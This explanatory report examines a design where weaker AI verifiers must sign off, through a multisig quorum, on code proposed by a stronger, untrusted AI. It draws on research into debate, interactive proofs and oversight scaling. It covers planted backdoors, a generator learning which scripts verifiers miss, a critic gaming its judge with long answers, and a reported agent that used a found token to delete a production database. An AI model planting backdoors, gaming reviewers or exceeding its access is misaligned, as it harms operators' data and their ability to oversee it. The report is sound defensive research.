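# Using weaker AIs to approve code proposed by a stronger AI

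## What is the design, and how does a proposal pass through it?

One way to make it safer for AIs to write and run code is to divide the work among several of them. A powerful AI, the generator, writes code but cannot run it. It submits its work in steps, each of which is a piece of code or a single action. Several less capable AIs, the verifiers, read each step and approve or reject it. A mechanism called a multisig runs the step only when enough verifiers have signed their approval. A written policy defines unacceptable actions, which must never happen.

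The arrangement suits operators who need a powerful AI's work but do not trust the AI. A weaker AI is easier to trust but cannot do the work. Trust here means having good evidence that an AI will not deliberately act against its operators, though it can still be wrong.

### Why divide the work?

*Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, a chapter by Jaan Tallinn and Richard Ngo, treats delegation and supervision as two distinct ways for people to deal with AI systems. Part of the case for giving these jobs to separate AIs concerns incentives rather than capability. An AI that has to finish a task has a reason to get past whatever blocks it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for using a separate AI to review risky actions in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The reviewer has only one job, which also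 makes its decisions easier to test.

People review requests badly when the requests keep coming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after fifty or more earlier requests. An AI checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than an owner would, but the gap between them and the checker is very large.

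In OpenAI's tests, Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better both at spotting risk and at working out what the user wanted, so a reviewer's weakness is a disadvantage. Operators accept it because they have more reason to believe that the weaker AI is honest. The design is worth having only if that AI can still judge code it could not have written.

### The parts and their limits

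| Part | What it does | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Writes code and submits it | Run the code, sign an approval or change the policy |
| Verifier | Reads a step, then signs an approval or gives reasons for a refusal | Run the code, or approve it alone if the rule requires more than one signature |
| Multisig | Counts valid signatures and runs the code when there are enough | Tell whether the code is safe |
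| Written policy | Lists the unacceptable actions | Settle cases that its writers did not foresee |

The entries for the generator matter most, because the rest of the design is useless if the generator has another way to act. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) compares an AI agent in this position to a courier. The agent announces what it wants to do, collects signed statements from independent services and takes them to a central hub. The hub checks the signatures and the policy, then either runs the action itself or issues a narrow permission for it. The agent cannot forge the statements because it holds none of the signing keys.

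A digital signature is a number calculated from a text and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check succeeds only if the secret key produced the signature and the text has not changed, so changing one character of a script invalidates every signature on it. In practice the signer signs a digest, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole text.

The quorum, written k-of-n, is the rule that at least k of the n verifiers must approve. For signed decisions about AI agents, *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) requires at least k valid signatures on the same record, each from a different registered signer. Each signer signs independently. Under a 2-of-3 rule, it takes two mistaken approvals to run a script that should be refused, or two mistaken refusals to block one that should run. In general, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to block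 a step, so raising k makes approval harder and blocking easier.

This arithmetic limits what the signers can authorise but has no effect on what the generator tries to do. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) tested several signing rules, including 2-of-3, with AI agents. In a controlled set-up, every false action went through when enough signers were compromised to satisfy the rule, and none did when fewer were. But in an earlier study that the paper also covers, the model Nemotron still proposed protected actions in 40–50% of cases in several sets where nobody could have assembled a valid false approval.

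### A script that deletes old backups

Suppose a company copies its customer database every night, and its storage is nearly full. An employee asks the generator to free some space. The written policy includes the rule "never delete the last usable backup". A backup is usable if the company could restore the database from it. There are three verifiers, and the quorum is two.

1. The generator writes a script. The script first restores the newest backup on a spare machine and stops if that fails. If it succeeds, the script deletes every backup more than thirty days old.
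2. The generator submits the script with a note on its purpose. The multisig stores the exact text and calculates its digest.
3. Each verifier reads the stored text and the policy without seeing the other verdicts.
4. Two verifiers approve and sign the digest. The other refuses, because the script keeps no record of what it deletes.
5. The multisig confirms that both signatures are valid, that they come from different verifiers and that they match the stored script. It then runs that script.

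If a second verifier had refused, the multisig would have had only one signature and would not have run the script. The script would have gone back to the generator with the verifiers' reasons for refusing, and the generator could have added the missing record and tried again.

Without step 2, an approval could end up attached to the wrong code. Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval adds protection only if a compromised agent cannot produce it and it specifies exactly what is approved. Their system puts each requested action into a standard form, has the approver's device sign a digest of that form and executes only the stored version. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes similar checks for AI agents that move digital assets. Before signing, the system confirms that a trusted policy engine approved the request, that the digest matches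 and that the approval has not expired.

The harmful version of the script is almost identical, but instead of restoring the newest backup, it only checks that a recent backup file exists. A fault has damaged every backup except one, which is forty days old. The check passes, and the script deletes everything older than thirty days, including the only usable copy. The original script would have stopped when the restoration failed.

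The generator may have weakened the check on purpose or just written a careless script, but the policy forbids the result either way. A verifier that reads only the text can't know that the recent files are damaged, but it can notice that the script never tests them. Such testing is standard advice. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards institute NIST, includes controls for checking the integrity of backups and for trial restorations from a sample of them.

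Something close to this happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the founder said that an AI coding agent had deleted the production database and all its volume-level backups in a single call, causing a 30-hour outage. The hosting company, Railway, gave a somewhat different account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable and that Railway later recovered the data. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. While fixing something unrelated, it found an access token on the user's machine and used it. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the older interface that the agent called did not. Verifiers would not have prevented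 the deletion as long as the agent could use that token without their approval.

### Misses and false alarms

Approving the harmful backup script is a miss, and rejecting the harmless one is a false alarm. A verifier's miss rate is the share of harmful proposals it approves, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless proposals it rejects. The system as a whole also has a miss rate and a false alarm rate, which can differ from an individual verifier's. In the harmless example, one verifier raised a false alarm, but the system did not because the other two signed.

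Lowering either the false alarm rate or the miss rate usually raises the other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a single AI checker that reviews a coding agent's actions before they run. The checker has a fast first stage, which blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage, which reconsiders only the blocked actions. The first stage alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5% on 10,000 ordinary actions and a miss rate of 6.6% on real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions. With the second stage added, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 cases, but both changes are in the direction one would expect when blocked actions get a second review.

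The harm done by a false alarm depends on what happens after a refusal. Anthropic's system returns the refusal to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and turns to a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the Codex reviewer, describes a similar loop in which the agent must find a materially safer path or ask the user. In one illustrative sample from inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues counted seven refusals among 720 reviewed actions, and the agent continued by a safer route after four of them. Returning reasons helps a generator correct an honest mistake, but a generator with bad intentions learns from them what the verifiers look for, which is one reason to limit the number of attempts.

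Both products use one reviewer, whereas the full design uses several with a quorum, and neither company relies on the reviewer being weaker than the agent. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their system does not guarantee security or protect against a model that strategically hides its intent. The full design is meant to handle such a model, so these products show that the workflow is practical but not whether the design would achieve that aim.

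### Where the ingredients come from

Rules that require two people to act together are much older than AI. The US Air Force used a "Two-Person Concept" for nuclear weapons, which a 2013 instruction describes as preventing a lone individual from performing an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure. Computer security has a general version called separation of privilege. Shostack's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* quotes the classic statement by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder that once two separate parties hold the two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credited the point to Roger Needham in 1973, give bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear launch commands as examples.

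NIST's catalogue includes a control for the backup example, which requires two qualified people to carry out any deletion of selected backups. NIST also suggests rotating the duty among staff to reduce the risk of collusion. The analogy with AI verifiers is shaky because NIST expects both qualified people to have the skill to judge whether the deletion follows policy. A verifier much less capable than the generator may lack that skill, and a second verifier with the same gap would not supply it.

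Multisig wallets apply the two-person idea in software. A cryptocurrency owner can require, say, two of three key holders to sign a payment before the wallet releases money, so one stolen key is not enough to take it. Bitcoin has supported such payments since the early 2010s. The signing half of the design works the same way, with a script in place of the payment and AIs in place of the key holders.

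The checking half resembles several proposals from online forums about AI safety. Logan Zoellner's *Bureaucracy of AIs* describes ways to combine many AIs of roughly human ability into a system more capable than any of them. In the simplest form, one AI answers a question and a second checks the answer for errors and risks. Larger versions add managers, problem solvers, inspectors and "police" AIs that enforce rules such as a ban on encrypted messages. Zoellner's safety argument starts with an AI that its makers are 99% sure will not turn on them. If the remaining 1% risk applied independently to each of 300 tasks, the chance of at least one betrayal would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Zoellner expects the other AIs to notice and report a single defector, and compares this to how blockchains get reliable results from participants who do not trust each other.

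JustisMills, who helped edit the post, was not persuaded. Zoellner requires each AI to be "weakly aligned", which includes answering truthfully and accepting shutdown, and JustisMills thought meeting those conditions would be harder than building the bureaucracy. An AI that wants to do well at its task also has a motive to gain influence over whatever checks it. Zoellner replied that each AI would have a fixed role and would end with the task, so it would have no career to advance, and conceded a further objection about cost. That reply addresses the risk of AIs seeking advancement better than the risk of an AI wanting its current answer approved. Zoellner's scheme also deliberately holds every AI to about human level, so it avoids the main difficulty of the present design, which is that a weak AI has to judge a much stronger one.

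Another forum post, *Stopping unaligned LLMs is easy!*, does propose that a simpler model check every output of a more powerful system before the output goes any further. It assumes that no single output can be superhuman, however clever the system becomes over many outputs. One commenter asked how an older model could check a drug formula a few symbols long for harm that appears years later. The author correctly answered that such a formula would break the assumption, but the commenter's point was that the assumption is a bad one.

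*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) describes the closest published architecture. An untrusted AI agent proposes an action, and the system draws up a structured record of the action, the relevant circumstances, the policy and the limits on any permission. Independent evaluators each approve that record, reject it or abstain, and a fixed rule combines their answers. Approval creates a temporary permission for that action alone, and the system logs the whole process. The paper calls for different kinds of evaluators because each kind overlooks different things. For example, an evaluator may apply the written rule correctly but use outdated information about the system. The evaluators include policy checkers, simulations and people, and the scheme does not require them to be weaker AIs. The full combination of a stronger generator, weaker AI verifiers and a multisig has no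 clear single inventor.

### Three ways to lose the backup

The company in the example could lose its last usable copy through a failure in any of three places, and fixing one would not fix the others.

The multisig doesn't ensure that the verifiers judge correctly. As *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* points out, a signature on a malicious decision is still valid. Two verifiers might overlook the weakened check in the harmful script and sign it. The multisig would then accept their signatures as designed, and the script would destroy the data.

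Unapproved code could still run. The generator might find a forgotten access token and use it to run a script that all three verifiers refused, or someone might swap the script's text after the verifiers have signed it. He and Yu assume that the verification machinery is sound, and their guarantees hold only if it is.

"Unacceptable" may not be well defined, even though the policy says to protect the last usable backup. Suppose the forty-day-old copy restores without errors but lacks the past forty days of orders, while a specialist could recover most of those orders from a newer, damaged file. The verifiers could read the script correctly and still disagree about which file the policy protects.

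## Why might a weaker AI be able to check a stronger one?

A verifier may be able to judge code it could not have written, mainly because checking an answer often takes much less work than finding one. A completed sudoku takes a minute or two to check, however long it took to solve. Cook's *Automation and Validation* applies this point to AI, arguing that a system that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable if its users can identify the 10% it gets wrong.

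For some problems, checking an answer is far faster than any known way of finding it, so a weaker AI might be able to check answers it couldn't find itself. For code, this argument is strong for confirming that a script is harmful, but much weaker for confirming that it is safe.

### A product that is easier to check than to compute

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two n × n matrices, A and B, by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, or a billion when n is 1,000. The fastest known methods need roughly n^2.37 steps. Suppose a powerful but untrusted computer returns a matrix C and claims that it equals AB. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way for a much weaker computer to check the claim:

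1. Toss a fair coin n times to make a column r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. This gives ABr without ever computing AB.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two results differ. If they agree, C has passed this round.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes n² multiplications. Each round does this three times, so it takes 3n² multiplications, or three million when n is 1,000. If C is correct, the results always agree, so there are no false alarms.

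A wrong C passes a round with probability at most 1/2, as the University of Washington's *lecture 13* proves. Let D = AB − C. Since C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry, say d in row i and column j. C passes only if every entry of Dr is zero, including entry i. Suppose every coin except the j-th has already landed. Those coins fix the rest of the sum for entry i, and the j-th coin adds either 0 or d to it. The two possible totals differ, so at most one of them can be zero.

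For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the computer returns C, which has 51 in place of 50. If r is (1, 0), ABr and Cr are both (19, 43), so the verifier misses the error. If r is (0, 1), ABr is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the verifier rejects C. The verifier catches the error with two of the four possible columns.

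Each repetition of the check with new random choices halves the maximum probability of error, so after k rounds it is at most 1/2^k (UIUC lecture slides, 2019). After 20 rounds, it is at most 1 in 1,048,576. For n = 1,000, those 20 rounds take 60 million multiplications instead of a billion, and the difference grows with n.

The bound holds for every wrong matrix, even one designed to pass, because the computer has to submit C before the verifier tosses the coins. If it had r in advance, it could build a wrong matrix that passes. An AI verifier's miss rate is an average over some set of test cases, so it need not hold for every script. A generator that learned which kinds of scripts a verifier misses could submit only those kinds, and showing the same script to the same verifier twenty times might produce the same mistake each time.

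### Harm has a witness, but safety usually does not

What a script does can depend on its input, which here means its arguments, the files it finds and the state of the machine. One input that leads to harm is enough to show that a script is harmful. That input, together with what the code does with it, is a witness to the harm.

For the harmful backup script, the witness is a storage system whose recent files are damaged and whose only usable copy is forty days old. Given that witness, a verifier needs little skill to trace the script to the deletion. It takes more skill to think of damaged files in the first place, and in a program of ten thousand lines, a weak verifier might be far from able to find the equivalent problem.

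Code is safe only if it is safe on every input. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, which is more than 10^38, so nobody can try them all. A million successful tests show only that the code is safe on those million inputs. Some programs have a formal proof that covers the rest, but no short demonstration of safety works for code in general.

This matters because approving a script means claiming that it is safe. A verifier normally approves a script after looking for a witness and finding none, which is poor evidence of safety if the verifier is weak. Theoretical computer science offers two ways to get help from strong AIs without trusting them. The verifier can question the generator, as in an interactive proof, or a second strong AI can look for a witness, as in a debate.

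### Questioning an untrusted expert

A common illustration of interactive proofs uses a red ball, a green ball and a verifier who cannot tell red from green. A prover claims that the balls have different colours. The verifier hides them, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A prover who can see the colours always answers correctly. If the balls were the same colour, the prover could only guess, and would answer correctly in 20 straight rounds less than once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, the verifier can therefore be confident that the colours differ, even without being able to see the difference.

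Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the standard definition, which goes back to work by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues in 1985. It has two conditions:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest prover gets the verifier to accept it with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever the prover does.

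The two error limits must add up to less than 1. In the backup example, ε_c caps the false alarm rate when the generator is honest, and ε_s caps the miss rate against any generator, however capable.

Interactive proofs can establish claims about every input. A theorem by Adi Shamir shows that they work for every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. That includes claims such as "no input of up to 1,000 bits makes this program delete the file", if the program always stops within a reasonable time. An interactive proof can therefore sometimes establish a claim that has no known short written proof. However, the prover in Shamir's theorem may need far more computing power than any real AI has. Later versions work with realistic provers, but they check a calculation that the prover has actually carried out, and no prover could test every input.

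Checking is also harder when it depends on facts outside the code. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that the classical results assume a calculation with a complete mathematical description, so they do not carry over when the calculation relies on an opaque source, such as human judgement or a database. In the worst case, the result depends on every answer from that source, so the verifier would have to check them all.

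Chen and colleagues get around this for what they call robust calculations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the answers are wrong. If the result can tolerate errors in 1% of the answers, their most efficient method needs the verifier to check roughly a hundred of them, however many the calculation used. The backup policy isn't robust in this sense. If only one of forty backups restores, a single wrong answer about that file can make an unacceptable deletion look harmless, and spot checks on a few files would probably miss it.

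### Letting a second strong AI look for the witness

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AIs take turns making short statements to a human judge, who decides which gave the most true and useful information. In principle, debate between perfect players can settle as many kinds of problems as interactive proofs can, and it still works when the calculation relies on a source whose workings can't be inspected.

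*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for a large code change. One AI writes the code, and a critic claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic disputes one step, a call to a library, and says that the library behaves differently. The first AI cites the documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs another version. The weaker AI judging the dispute then only has to look up a version number.

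The exchange about the backup script would be much shorter. The critic describes the damaged files, the generator answers that the script checks the newest backup first, and the critic points to the line that does this check. A verifier can see that the line tests only whether a file exists.

Chen and colleagues doubt some of the assumptions behind debate, which needs two equally capable AIs with the right incentives, one of which has to be truthful. Irving and colleagues had already noted that their proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Refuting a lie is easy when the critic has a witness, but much harder when it has none and the generator defends its code with a long argument.

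In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates between people in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but its factors are not public. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, and splits this into two claims, that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably say which one could also factor the number.

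Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular trick would fool a judge, but they could construct less obvious versions for all of the physics questions they studied. They concluded that debate can support an argument only if the argument is small enough for someone to find a single flaw in it, or robust enough to fail only when many of its steps are wrong. For code, this means a critic may have good reason to think a large program is unsafe and still lose the debate, because it cannot produce an input that proves the program unsafe.

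Prover-estimator debate is an attempt to fix this by changing what the critic has to do:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator, who takes the critic's place, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of those probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two continue with that smaller claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

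In the RSA example, the estimator can give each half a probability of 50%. To win, the prover has to show whether one of these probabilities is too high or too low. It can't do that without knowing something about the factors, so the bad argument fails even though nobody has found the flaw in it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using not much more computation than the prover. An honest prover can also win, but only if it can find a way to break its claim into smaller claims that is stable, meaning that small changes in the smaller claims' probabilities don't have a large effect on the conclusion. An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which led to an error in the main theorem that three later co-authors found and corrected.

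The protocol rejects a correct argument if every efficient way of breaking it up is unstable, so it trades more false alarms for fewer misses. That seems the right trade for a risky deletion. With software, the prover would have to supply enough reliable tests that the code probably works even if the estimator has doubts about each one. However, the main theorems cover only problems where a "yes" and a "no" each have a proof that someone with enough time could check. If a safe script has no such proof, this kind of debate will not supply one.

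### How weaker AIs have done as judges

Hammond and Adam-Day tested several of these ideas on code. They took 4,877 programming problems from a collection called APPS, each with two human-written solutions, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini put a subtle bug into one solution of each pair. The median change was seven characters. The more capable GPT-4o was the prover, and GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, which accepted or rejected each program. In the questioning protocols, the prover argued for acceptance whether or not the program was correct.

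| Protocol | What the verifier could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | The problem and the program | Baseline |
| Single message | One statement from a prover | Modest gain in accuracy |
| Questioning | Answers from one prover | Gain of around 11% |
| Separate questioning | Answers from two provers who could not confer | Gain of around 11%, and the fewest programs misjudged in all ten attempts |
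| Debate | Arguments from two provers on opposite sides | Modest gain in accuracy |

The researchers trained the models for eight rounds, each on conversations in which the models had succeeded. This also made the lone verifier reject too many programs. When the researchers changed the training to correct this, the lone verifier became much more accurate, so the 11% partly reflects a poor baseline.

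Debate had the same trouble with rejections. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that a prover arguing against a program has the easier job because it only has to claim that one line has a bug, while its opponent has to defend every line. The asymmetry that helps a verifier recognise harm can therefore also cause false alarms if the verifier doesn't check the alleged bug. The verifier's own model wrote the bugs used in the experiment, so it was a mild test of a design meant to handle flaws that a stronger AI might plant.

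*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses newer models and shows more clearly when a critic helps. A strong model proposed an answer, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged the answer. For comparison, the weaker model also judged answers that the proposer had defended without a critic. The judge's score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

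| Task | Stronger model (share solved alone) | Weaker verifier (share solved alone) | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
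| Logic puzzles | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

The Gemini result is the most encouraging for this design. The verifier could solve only about one in eight puzzles by itself, but it became much better at judging answers once it had a critic's objection to check. On code, however, only one of the three pairs improved. Where critics did help, the share of wrong answers that verifiers accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers they rejected changed little.

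Elasky and colleagues also measured whether checking is easier than producing, and found that it was for every pair. Models that solved 60–74% of problems judged 76–91% of answers correctly. The comparison slightly favours checking, because a guess on a yes-or-no question is often right. This gap did not predict where debate would help. For debate to help, the critic had to be better than the unaided verifier at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the verifier had to check the critic's objection for itself. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one, when it tended to summarise the objection instead. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an operator could test both conditions before relying on a critic.

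One objection from the critic was enough, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a critic need not use much compute. But the successful verifiers were almost exactly as accurate as their critics, and these critics had no reason to hide a fault. If the critic were a copy of an untrustworthy generator and kept quiet about a harmful script, the verifier would have to search for the fault without help.

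Other tests give less reason for confidence. Elasky and Nakasako had earlier found no meaningful benefit from debate with smaller models, such as GPT-5-mini judged by GPT-5-nano. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known technologies. Human judges, about half of whom started from a false belief, improved from 41% to 58%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be chance. Debate may suit code better than these factual questions, because code gives the judge a program to trace.

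A critic can also exploit the verifier. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a critic helped a weaker judge stay reliable while a stronger model trained on mathematics problems. In preliminary runs without a word limit, however, the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this but left critics less room to explain a complicated fault.

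### What the backup design has and lacks

The harmful backup script is a favourable case for the verifiers because it is short, a simple example is enough to show its fault, and they see its full text. If the operators allowed it, a verifier could also confirm the fault by running the script on a spare machine with one deliberately damaged file.

The design as described doesn't assign any model to find that witness. All three verifiers are weak, and they see the script and the generator's note on its purpose, but no argument against it. They also cannot question the generator, except by refusing a script and waiting for a new one. Adding a strong critic that writes one short objection before the verifiers vote would improve the design with little extra work, provided the operators have some reason to think the critic won't hide problems in the generator's script.

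A weaker AI reviewing code mostly can't get these mathematical guarantees. Freivalds' method works because "C equals AB" has an exact meaning and the verifier needs only the three matrices. The backup policy meets neither condition, because people can disagree about what "usable" means and the script doesn't show the state of the files. A restoration test would show the state of each file, but running it takes extra work.

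High stakes are also a problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, relies on debate together with continued training, and claims this is sufficient only in low-stakes contexts, where no single mistake does much damage. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is likewise about winning on average. A verifier that is right on average could still approve code that deletes the company's last usable backup, and the company may be unable to undo that.

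## How often do weaker AIs catch harmful code?

In recent tests, AI reviewers missed between about a fifth and three fifths of the harmful code changes. In one test that also included harmless changes, they rejected 8–10% of the harmless ones. Most of the tests use flaws that began as accidents, and few ensure that the reviewer is weaker than whoever wrote the code. The main study of what happens as the capability gap grows uses simpler, artificial games.

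### Oversight as a rated game

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a contest in which one AI tries to do something forbidden and another tries to stop it. Models played against one another in both roles and received a separate rating for each.

The ratings follow the Elo system from chess, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. If the overseer's rating is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

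1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer wins half its games when both sides have equal ratings, 91% when it is 400 points ahead, and 9% when it is 400 points behind. Engels and colleagues chose the ratings that best fitted the win rates they observed.

They also measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They admit this is imperfect, since people may vote for the answer they like rather than the one from the more capable model.

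Engels and colleagues expected skill at any one game to have two plateaus when plotted against general ability. Below some level of ability g₁, a model can't play at all, much as a toddler can't play chess, so a small improvement makes no difference. Above some higher level g₂, the model already plays as well as anyone can. Between the two, they assumed that skill rises in a straight line:

- E = E₁ if g ≤ g₁
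- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g₁ < g < g₂
- E = E₂ if g ≥ g₂

Here g is general ability, E is the rating at the game, and α is the number of points that each point of g adds to E. The test was a counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Models wrote programs to play it, and the programs' ratings showed both plateaus and the slope between them, with some scatter among the weaker models.

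### The Backdoor Code game

One of their four oversight games is close to the design in this report. It uses 225 competition-level Python problems from APPS, the collection that Hammond and Adam-Day also used. A backdoor in this game is hidden behaviour that makes a program give a wrong answer on one particular input.

1. The generator receives a problem with a correct solution and suggests five ideas for a backdoor.
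2. It picks the most promising idea and rewrites the solution to include it.
3. It names the input that should trigger the backdoor.
4. The researchers run the program. It has to pass the original tests, which the generator hasn't seen, and give a wrong output on the trigger. The generator has up to five attempts, and it loses if none of them works.
5. The researchers remove all comments from the code. The verifier then judges five times whether the program contains a backdoor, and the majority verdict counts.

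Even the strongest generators won at most about half of their games against the weakest verifiers. But generators gained much more from general ability than verifiers did, which is a bad sign for the design if the trend continues. Stronger generators gained because they more often produced a working backdoor. Their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the verifier, which is more reassuring.

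The game doesn't penalize a verifier for flagging a clean program, so a verifier that rejected everything would never lose. The game therefore doesn't measure the false alarm rate. Engels and colleagues also point out that the backdoors were often obvious to people, and that real attacks can involve many files.

### Success at a 400-point gap

Engels and colleagues then estimated how often overseers would succeed against an AI 400 Arena points above them.

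| Game | What the overseer has to do | Who improved with general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one hidden killer | Both sides, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side after three rounds | Judges only | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A verifier recognises a planted fault | Both sides, generators more | 10.0% |
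| Wargames | A monitor keeps an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Mostly monitors | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest figure, 51.7%, which is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The debate set-up comes from a 2024 study in which Kenton and colleagues replaced human judges with weak AIs on many tasks. Engels and colleagues added a wider range of models, which let them fit a trend.

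These estimates go beyond the data. Arena ratings for the models in the study ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no pair was more than 274 points apart. The researchers extended the fitted lines to a gap of 400 points and assumed that neither side reached its upper plateau. They ran most of the games between February and April 2025, with models far weaker than the best ones now.

For Backdoor Code, that assumption is hard to reconcile with their own finding. If stronger generators do better only because more of their backdoors work, the gain has to stop once all of them work. The verifier's success rate would then equal the share of working backdoors it catches, and a stronger generator would not lower it further. The 10.0% may therefore be too pessimistic, unless much stronger generators also start to write subtler backdoors.

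### Nested oversight

Nested oversight can split a large capability gap into smaller ones. A trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Every stage has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply together each stage's chance of success. The estimates in the table already assume the best number of stages for each game.

Suppose an overseer has a 600-point advantage in some game over an opponent of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating. The operators ultimately want to oversee an AI 1,000 points above their first overseer. In a single stage, the overseer is 400 points behind (600 − 1,000) and succeeds 9% of the time. With five stages of 200 points, each overseer is 400 points ahead (600 − 200) and succeeds 91% of the time. The chance that all five succeed is (10/11)^5,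 or about 62%.

Without that initial advantage, adding stages makes success less likely. If the total gap is 400 points and neither side has an edge at equal ability, one stage again succeeds 9% of the time. With two stages of 200 points, each stage succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed about 6% of the time.

Nested oversight therefore needs a game that favours the overseer, and it works better if overseers also gain more from general ability than their opponents do. They do in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, so the best number of stages rises with the gap in ability between the weaker and stronger AIs. In Backdoor Code, verifiers start ahead, but generators catch up as general ability increases. There, two stages are best within a limited range of ability gaps, and a single stage is best for larger gaps.

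The assumption that winning the game makes the next AI trustworthy is harder to justify. A verifier that recognises a backdoor stops one program but does not make the generator that wrote it more honest. A further step, such as retraining, would have to use successful oversight to produce an AI fit to oversee others. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the stages may not be independent. A hidden fault in an early overseer could pass up the whole chain.

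### Are a stronger generator's mistakes harder to spot?

Honest mistakes seem harder to catch when a stronger AI makes them. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to 2,347 mathematics problems, along with questions on general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison covers only problems that every generator got wrong at least once, so the gap isn't simply due to the stronger model failing on harder problems.

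Weak generators often contradicted themselves or made other obvious mistakes, while strong ones tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Using a better verifier did not help much. GPT-4o clearly outperformed the small Qwen2.5-7B when the generator was weak, but its advantage shrank as generators improved.

Zhou and colleagues found that these verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which may explain part of the trouble. On hard problems, the verifier's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections. A verifier that works this way benefits little from the fact that checking is easier than solving.

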